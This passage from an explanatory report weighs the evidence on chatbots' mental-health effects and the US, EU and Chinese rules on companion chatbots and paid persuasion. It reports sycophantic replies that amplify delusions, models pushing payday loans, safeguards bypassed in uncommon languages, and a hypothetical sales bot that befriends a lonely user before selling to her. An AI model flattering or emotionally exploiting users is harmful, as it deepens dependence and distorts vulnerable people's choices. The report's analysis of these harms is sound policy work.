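| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column uses shares from 2025, which may be out of date because both the models and their users have changed since then. The rows also overlap, since one person can show more than one sign.

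To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside experts review them, and used software to look for matches in real conversations. The suicide figure covers only explicit signs, so Dana's remark about being a burden to everyone would probably not count. The guide for emotional attachment is meant to distinguish ordinary use from an exclusive bond that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

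OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change significantly as its methods improved. It doesn't seem to have published newer ones. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

### Small errors in counting rare conditions

Software like this misses some people who are in trouble and flags some who aren't. False alarms matter a lot when a condition is rare, because there are so many healthy people to flag by mistake. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

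Suppose the software flags 700 of every million users for psychosis or mania, which matches the 0.07%, and catches 80% of the real cases. If it wrongly flags one healthy user in 10,000, about 100 of the 700 are false alarms. The other 600 are 80% of the real cases, so there are about 750 real cases. If it wrongly flags five healthy users in 10,000, about 500 of the 700 are false alarms and there are only about 250 real cases. The software would be right about more than 99.9% of healthy users either way, but the number of real cases would differ by a factor of three.

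OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but its announcement gives no rate for either kind, so the estimates are only a rough guide to scale. They also don't show how many different people are in trouble over a year. If the same users showed signs of psychosis every week, the yearly share would equal the weekly 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%.

Even exact figures wouldn't show what ChatGPT caused. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so a product with this many users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal, whatever the product does. Attachment to ChatGPT couldn't exist without ChatGPT, but the estimate can't show whether those 1.2 million people were worse off than they would have been without a chatbot.

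### How many suicides to expect anyway

The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at about the same rate as everyone else, and chatbots had no effect at all, the number of deaths among them would be:

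1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 a year

That is almost 300 a day. Many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last week, and some would have told it how they felt. A list of such cases, however long, therefore can't prove that chatbots increase the number of suicides. It can't rule that out either, and a transcript can still be strong evidence about one person's death.

If chatbots raised the number of deaths by 1%, they would add 1,080 a year. That increase could easily go unseen, because nobody knows how many deaths to expect to within 1%. The global rate moved by about that much between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chance is a smaller obstacle, since it rarely moves a count of 108,000 by more than about 650. A researcher who knew exactly how many deaths to expect could therefore detect the increase.

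ChatGPT's users also differ from the world's population in age and country. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) reports that WHO's regional suicide rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. If a researcher placed 2% of users in one of these regions when they lived in the other, the expected number of suicides would be off by 1,800. Small children rarely die by suicide and rarely have ChatGPT accounts, so the rate among users might be above 9 per 100,000 for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

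Lives saved by chatbots would be just as hard to see. If they prevented 1,000 suicides a year and contributed to 1,000 others, the total wouldn't change.

### When the illness comes first

Illness affects who uses chatbots, so researchers can't show what chatbots cause just by comparing people who use them a lot with people who don't, instead of looking at totals.

Sometimes the supposed effect is the cause, which is called reverse causation. UCSF (2026) quotes the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma on a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and don't cause it. Long nights with a chatbot could also be a symptom.

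People also choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who are struggling have more reason to. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,500 young American adults, 34% of whom had turned to chatbots for mental health support. They had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the others. Who chooses to use chatbots could alone explain that difference. For example, a group of 1,000 young adults might include 300 who are anxious. If 55% of the anxious ones and 25% of the rest asked a chatbot for support, there would be 340 users, or 34% of the group. Nearly half of the users would be anxious, compared with a fifth of the non-users, even though the chatbot hadn't made anyone anxious.

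Finally, an illness can cause both heavy use and a later crisis, much as Dana's divorce could have caused both her chatbot use and her loneliness. This is called confounding. If depression kept her up late using the chatbot in October and put her in hospital in December, researchers might wrongly blame the chatbot. They can reduce the problem by comparing Dana only with other depressed people, but if those people are less severely depressed, the comparison will still make the chatbot look more harmful than it is. Drugs can also confound a case, as with Shah and Morrin's patient.

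*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* is a survey that measured everything on one occasion, so it can't separate these explanations. Chatbots could still be harmful, because a chatbot can worsen the illness that led someone to use it.

### What psychiatric records show

Doctors' notes are a better source than lawsuits in one respect, since they also cover patients with no complaint against a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings in notes from September 2022 to June 2025, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients.

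For 38 patients, the notes suggested that a chatbot might have worsened their condition. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as making sense of their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search must have missed many users. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". The search probably also missed helpful uses, perhaps more of them than harmful ones, because a nurse has more reason to note that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's paranoia than that it kept him company. The number of notes about harm rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

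The Danish researchers couldn't tell how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot. They also didn't know how many of the 54,000 used one. If a quarter did, the 38 would be about one in 355 users, and if one in 20 did, about one in 71. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, from a German outpatient clinic, notes that there are few estimates of such use among patients.

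Østergaard accepts that the records don't prove causation, but argues that researchers know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That seems fair as advice to patients. People can reasonably avoid a risk before anyone has measured it, especially when they lose little by avoiding it.

Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes described some involvement with AI. In 28 of them, a chatbot seemed to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the other 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

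Of the 28 whose psychosis seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the recipe group. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference could also arise because doctors ask new patients more about what they were doing when their symptoms began.

A first episode didn't mean the patient had been well before, since 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and had amplified existing symptoms in 18. This is the best evidence so far on whether chatbots more often bring on new symptoms or amplify existing ones, though it depends on notes that doctors wrote for other purposes.

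Two of the paper's comparisons are weaker than they look. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, its notably flattering model, in May 2024. But more than half of the study period came after that date, and chatbots had become much more popular by then. Bergson and colleagues also write that their rate, 0.013% of patients, converges with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because their rate is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of all users or messages during ordinary use.

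Like the Danish researchers, the Vanderbilt team lacked the most useful comparison group, which would be similar patients who used chatbots just as much and did not get worse.

### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". They add that systematic studies are lacking, so their conclusion doesn't show that chatbots are safe. They think chatbots might amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable. They also cite evidence that vulnerable people use AI more, which would mean that the heaviest users are the people it could harm most.

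They go further on dependence, writing that some users have developed, or are at risk of, "pathological emotional dependence" on chatbots. They base this partly on OpenAI's 0.15% figure, which overstates the finding, since OpenAI reported only "potentially heightened" attachment. They describe the evidence on companion chatbots in general as early and mixed.

The Vanderbilt results, which came out eight months later, don't overturn this assessment. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, likewise finds that reports of psychosis can suggest how a chatbot might worsen a delusion but can't establish that it does.

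### What data is missing

| Missing data | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Conversation logs linked to medical records | Whether the symptoms or the chatbot's encouragement came first |
| Follow-up over several years | Whether effects build up, fade or reverse |
| Research on minors | Whether results from adults apply to teenagers, who are at the centre of several lawsuits |
| Conversations in languages other than English | Whether safeguards work as well for most of the world's people |
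| Comparison groups of equally heavy users who stayed well | Which chatbot behaviours are real warning signs |
| Outside access to live advertising systems | Who sees which ads, during which conversations, and what they buy |

The gap in the evidence on minors is awkward because legislators worry about them most. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services found documented harms to adults and minors, but described these as correlated with chatbots and called the scientific evidence on minors limited. The concern about languages also has some basis, since Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data.

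Most of the missing data on conversations and advertising already exists on company servers. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which summarises the company's joint research with the MIT Media Lab, suggests that outsiders can help to study such records. But in such collaborations, the company decides who takes part and what they can see. Opening the records to everyone would be worse, because they include very private conversations, such as those about suicide.

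Outsiders have relied on simulated accounts to study advertising in chatbots. These accounts can show that an ad appears under a question about insomnia, but they have no history of real distress and never buy anything.

### Experiments that don't put people at risk

No ethics committee should let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that agrees that their situation is hopeless, but researchers can still learn a lot by comparing ordinary chatbots with safer ones.

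One way to show cause is to randomise an extra safeguard, so that nobody loses existing protection. Suppose every user who mentions suicide gets the usual crisis line, and a random half also get an offer to talk to a trained counsellor straight away. If fewer people in that half than in the other need emergency care over the next six months, the offer probably helped.

Companies could also release a safety update in stages, with chance deciding which regions get it first. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut undesirable replies about suicide by 65%, but that is a change in what ChatGPT wrote, and the company didn't report what happened to the users. Suppose emergency visits for self-harm fell from 50 to 44 per 100,000 users in regions that had the update and from 50 to 48 in regions still waiting for it. Then:

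effect of the update = (44 − 50) − (48 − 50) = −4 per 100,000 users

Subtracting the change in the regions still waiting for the update removes the effect of anything common to all regions, such as the season. The visits have to be counted from hospital data, not chats, because people might stop mentioning suicide to a stricter chatbot. Holding back a safeguard that almost certainly works would be wrong, so this design suits updates that a company would release gradually anyway. It could also provide evidence on teenagers, if a company introduced new protections for them in stages.

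Even the largest imaginable trial could fail to detect a small change in suicides. Suppose OpenAI randomly gave half of its 1.2 billion users a safer model for a year. Each half would otherwise have about 54,000 suicides, so a 1% reduction would prevent 540, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Attempts are a more practical measure because there are more of them. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. A 1% reduction would then be about 10,800 attempts, well beyond what chance would plausibly produce. Hospitals never see many of these attempts, so the trial would also have to survey people.

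Linking chats to medical records would make it possible to look for larger effects in smaller groups. Suppose researchers would expect 30 suicides a year among 100,000 people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. If there were 60, the increase would be obvious in that group, even though it would be too small to notice in a total of 108,000 suicides. The researchers would still have to find out whether these people had been more ill to begin with.

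A study planned by UCSF and Stanford could help show what chatbots cause. UCSF announced that the two universities would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, starting in 2026. Using the dates in both, researchers could check whether a patient's beliefs changed before or after the chatbot began to endorse them. They could also compare each patient's chats in the week before a crisis with those from a calmer month. This would rule out explanations that don't change from month to month, such as family history, but not an early, unnoticed phase of the illness. Sarma hopes to find patterns in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

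To measure the effects of advertising, a company could withhold ads from a random group of users and let independent researchers compare the answers each group receives, what they buy and how they use the chatbot. The users in that group would lose only the ads. Researchers could test OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and check whether people who see ads buy things they later regret.

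## What do laws and company safeguards do about each kind of influence?

Legislators have acted without waiting for such experiments. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, mostly to reduce emotional harms such as dependence and self-harm, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Paid persuasion falls mainly under general rules on advertising and manipulation.

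### Deceptive advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, calls a practice deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

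The supplement maker's hidden line in the system prompt looks deceptive by this test. Dana would reasonably assume the recommendation was the chatbot's own advice, and she would probably trust it less if she knew about the payment. The FTC has also said since 2015 that an ad is deceptive if its format makes people think it comes from an independent source.

The FTC would have a harder case if the chatbot labeled the capsules "Sponsored" but gave melatonin only half a sentence at the sponsor's request. The label and every sentence would be accurate, so the FTC would have to argue that the answer as a whole misled Dana about how fair the comparison was. The sponsor might reply that disclosure hardly matters to buyers, citing the e-book experiment, in which labels had no significant effect on choices. But that result could equally mean that the labels were inadequate.

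The FTC would also need the contract or the system prompt, because nobody can tell from a reply alone whether someone paid for it. Even when it wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 unless the company has broken a more specific rule or an earlier order.

Section 5 covers commerce, so it is a poor fit for a party that pays to have a chatbot argue about the minimum wage. The FTC has shown some interest in politics, though. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July the agency asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that provide answers. Such a policy would be easiest to apply to a company that had promised neutral answers, because the FTC could then try to show that the promise was false.

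### Manipulation and political advertising in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. To apply the ban, a regulator must show that a system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that these seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that people chose something they would not otherwise have chosen, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if they were not meant to. But because of the word "purposefully", it is debatable whether the ban covers a chatbot that picked up a manipulative habit in training.

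Persuading someone to buy a $20 bottle of capsules would almost certainly not count as significant harm. Pushing payday loans on someone who couldn't afford insulin, as most models did in Wu and colleagues' experiment, would come much closer. It might also break a second ban in the Act, on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

Ordinary hidden promotions are more a matter for EU consumer law, which requires businesses to make clear when a message is commercial.

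The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label, the sponsor's name and a notice with details such as the amount paid. It covers messages from political actors, and other messages designed to influence a vote or a law, normally when someone pays for them or runs them as part of a campaign. It also forbids targeting people using profiles of their political opinions.

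If a party paid for a chatbot that argued against each user's existing view of basic income, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot might therefore break the regulation twice, by hiding the sponsor and by choosing arguments based on users' opinions. What counts as one advertisement is less clear when the chatbot writes a different remark for every user. If its owner slanted the answers out of personal conviction, a regulator would have to prove that the owner designed them to influence a vote or legislation.

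### What the companion laws require

New York and California each passed a companion chatbot law in 2025 and a stricter one for minors in 2026. Only the 2025 laws were in force by early December 2026.

| Law | Main requirements | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Tell users they aren't talking to a human; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
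| California's SB 243 | Suicide protocol for all users; break reminders for known minors | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's 2026 law | No flattery, claimed relationships or ten other features for minors | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Time limits for minors; limits on flattery and selling | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation; harmed children and parents | Mostly 1 July 2027 |

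The 2025 laws would do little about Dana's dependence. *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another every three hours if the conversation continues. Dana stops after two hours, so she would see one notice a night, and she already knows what it says. The law's other main duty, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, is to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

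The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a similar protocol, and from July 2027 operators must report how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in distress or if the software got better at detecting distress. The break reminders, also every three hours, are required only for users the operator knows are minors, which gives operators an incentive not to find out users' ages.

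SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, removes much of this incentive. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The daily limit covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it could switch to another company's app.

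SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming feelings, encouraging emotional reliance or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". It restricts paid persuasion too. Operators can't use personal information from a child's chats to target ads, and they must try to prevent the chatbot from presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

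Under a new California law, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a chatbot operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. These requirements are less strict than Lecher (2026) suggests in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which says operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

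SB 1119 also appears to leave a six-month gap in the duties towards known minors. It deletes SB 243's version of these duties, including the break reminders, and gives no separate date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties start in July.

New York's newer law covers more chatbots than California's. California's law covers systems that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. JCOTS notes that such exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, and requires operators to check that a user is an adult before offering the banned features. The broader coverage is sensible because most people who use AI for company use general-purpose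 chatbots.

### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 that would go further for adults. Providers would have to watch for signs of dependence and intervene, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave. If a user clearly expressed an intention to die by suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

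Dana would only just get the two-hour reminder. But a company can look for dependence only by analysing people's private conversations, and OpenAI's attempts to count distressed users show how easily software that does this could flag the wrong people.

### Inquiries and enforcement

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to minors. An inquiry like this gathers information and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. A year later the FTC began a broader investigation, described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and in October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

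State attorneys general began by sending letters, and in August 2025, 44 of them demanded better protection for children. That December, dozens wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asking for independent audits, safety tests before release and warnings to users who had received harmful replies. The letters created no new legal duties, but the companies will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

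Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist. Deception should be easier to prove in that case than in the eight states' broader suits against OpenAI, because the chatbot made a specific, checkable claim.

Italy fined Replika €5 million under privacy law, partly for inadequate age checks, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

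Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026. The House had approved a bill that would require break reminders for minors after three hours, while a Senate bill would ban minors from using AI companions. A White House order discourages states from regulating AI but exempts child safety, which helps explain why so many state laws focus on minors.

### What company safeguards achieve

Companies have introduced many of these protections themselves. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and gives a more restricted version to those it thinks are minors. It has also added parental controls and break reminders, and in August 2026 it introduced a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025.

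Companies mostly report that these features exist and say much less about what they change. An age check can mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child, so an evaluation should give both error rates. A company could test break reminders by randomly varying when users see them and measuring whether people stop, sleep more or just click "continue". OpenAI says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). If so, break reminders and California's time limits would affect only a small group of heavy users, though that group may need them most.

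Outside evidence on parental alerts is limited. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. So the alerts can fail, but with only four accounts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

Most of the published figures concern what the chatbot writes:

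| Safeguard | Reported effect | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral and safer replies about suicide | 65% fewer undesirable replies after an October 2025 update | OpenAI |
| Training against encouraging emotional reliance | About 80% fewer undesirable replies after the same update | OpenAI |
| Training against sycophancy | Flattering replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in a targeted test | OpenAI |

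Outside tests are less encouraging. Flattery was still common among the 2026 models in the deliberately difficult conversations of *FIGS*. A chatbot can therefore improve a lot on its company's own test and still flatter users.

OpenAI also routes some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. The benefit probably depends on which model takes over, since reasoning alone made little difference in *DelusionEval*. Routing could make a chatbot seem to change personality just when a user is most upset. Researchers could test whether routing helps by randomly routing borderline conversations and asking users the next day if they had sought help.

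### A sales agent that makes friends first

Advertising law focuses on whether a message is misleading and who paid for it. Laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate how a chatbot behaves and what it does when a user is in danger, regardless of who pays for it. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, argue that a single disclosure doesn't protect people enough from companion chatbots, because the risk builds over the relationship.

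An AI sales agent could exploit the gap between these approaches. Suppose the supplement maker runs a clearly labelled agent called Wren and instructs it to befriend customers before selling to them. For six weeks, Wren asks Dana about her sister, remembers the divorce and sells her nothing. Then it recommends the capsules, and later a $60 monthly membership "so we can keep our evenings". Everything it tells her about the products is true.

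The FTC would have trouble finding a deceptive message, because Dana knows that Wren is software and knows who runs it. The FTC could still point to any claim that Wren recommended the membership because it cared about her. It could also call the practice unfair, but it would have to show substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The firm would answer that Dana can cancel at any time.

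The EU's ban on manipulation fits Wren's method better, and the system prompt would be good evidence of purpose. But a regulator would still have to show that $720 a year, or the distress of losing Wren, was significant harm.

The firm might argue that Wren is a customer service bot and so exempt from SB 243. That argument seems weak, because Wren's evening conversations are about a divorce. Even if SB 243 applies, it mainly requires the firm to have a suicide protocol. New York's newer law exempts customer service bots only if they can't talk about anything else, so it would cover Wren. But its bans no longer apply once the firm has checked that Dana is an adult.

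From July 2027, SB 1119 would require the firm to take reasonable measures against the membership pitch if Dana were 16. Extending that rule to adults would be a fairly modest way to close the gap. A regulator could enforce it from the transcript, without proving that Dana was dependent or that the capsules didn't work. China's draft comes closest to covering the adult case, since it would forbid using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions.

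### Privacy

Age checks can require an identity document or a photograph of the user's face, even from adults. New York's newer law reduces this privacy problem by requiring operators to offer at least one method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must also delete the age data immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions.

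California lets operators skip the age check if they protect everyone as they would a child. This is better for privacy but restricts adults. In *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), an industry coalition led by CalChamber objected to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that a law about children's safety shouldn't create new duties towards adults. A legislature can't fully satisfy both this objection and concerns about privacy, because an operator that doesn't know who is a child must either ask or treat everyone alike. I think California's choice is reasonable for protections that adults would hardly notice, such as a ban on relationship-based sales pitches, but less so for a two-hour daily limit.

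Stored conversations pose a bigger risk. SB 1119 requires operators to keep records of some conversations about self-harm for at least three years, which would help families and investigators. But a company may not survive that long. Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for Character.AI assets that include users' chat histories. SB 1119's ban on selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot doesn't take effect until July 2027.

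### Free speech

Judge Conway's early ruling in the Garcia case left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Companies may also argue that users have a right to receive that output. JCOTS considers it too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds.

Rules about advertising are easier to defend in court, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. Rules about time limits or linked accounts also seem easier to defend than rules about what a chatbot may say. New York's newer law seems vulnerable because it forbids output that a chatbot presents as its "personal opinions". A court might see that as a restriction on content, even though the aim is to stop chatbots from posing as friends. JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features instead of content, but a feature such as flattery is hard to separate from content.

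### Losing useful support

Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Some of them may have nobody else to ask. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that bans, content restrictions and age verification could cut children off from beneficial tools without protecting them much. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

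This is a good argument against banning minors from chatbots, but a weaker one against California's law, which lets minors keep using them. OpenAI supported SB 1119 partly for that reason. Parental controls also depend on a parent who knows about the account and whom the child can safely trust.

New York's newer law could make chatbots less helpful to minors at risk of suicide. It bars chatbots from asking minors unsolicited questions about their emotions that go beyond a direct response, and from using health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions suicide on Monday night and writes on Tuesday evening that she is tired of being a burden. A good reply would take Monday's message into account and ask whether she is in danger, but a cautious operator might prevent the chatbot from doing either.

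California exempts information needed for a child's safety from its memory restriction, but New York's new law has no similar exception. New York's 2025 law still requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, so they could argue that asking is part of that duty. The state's attorney general can issue rules under the new law, and a clear safety exception would remove the doubt.
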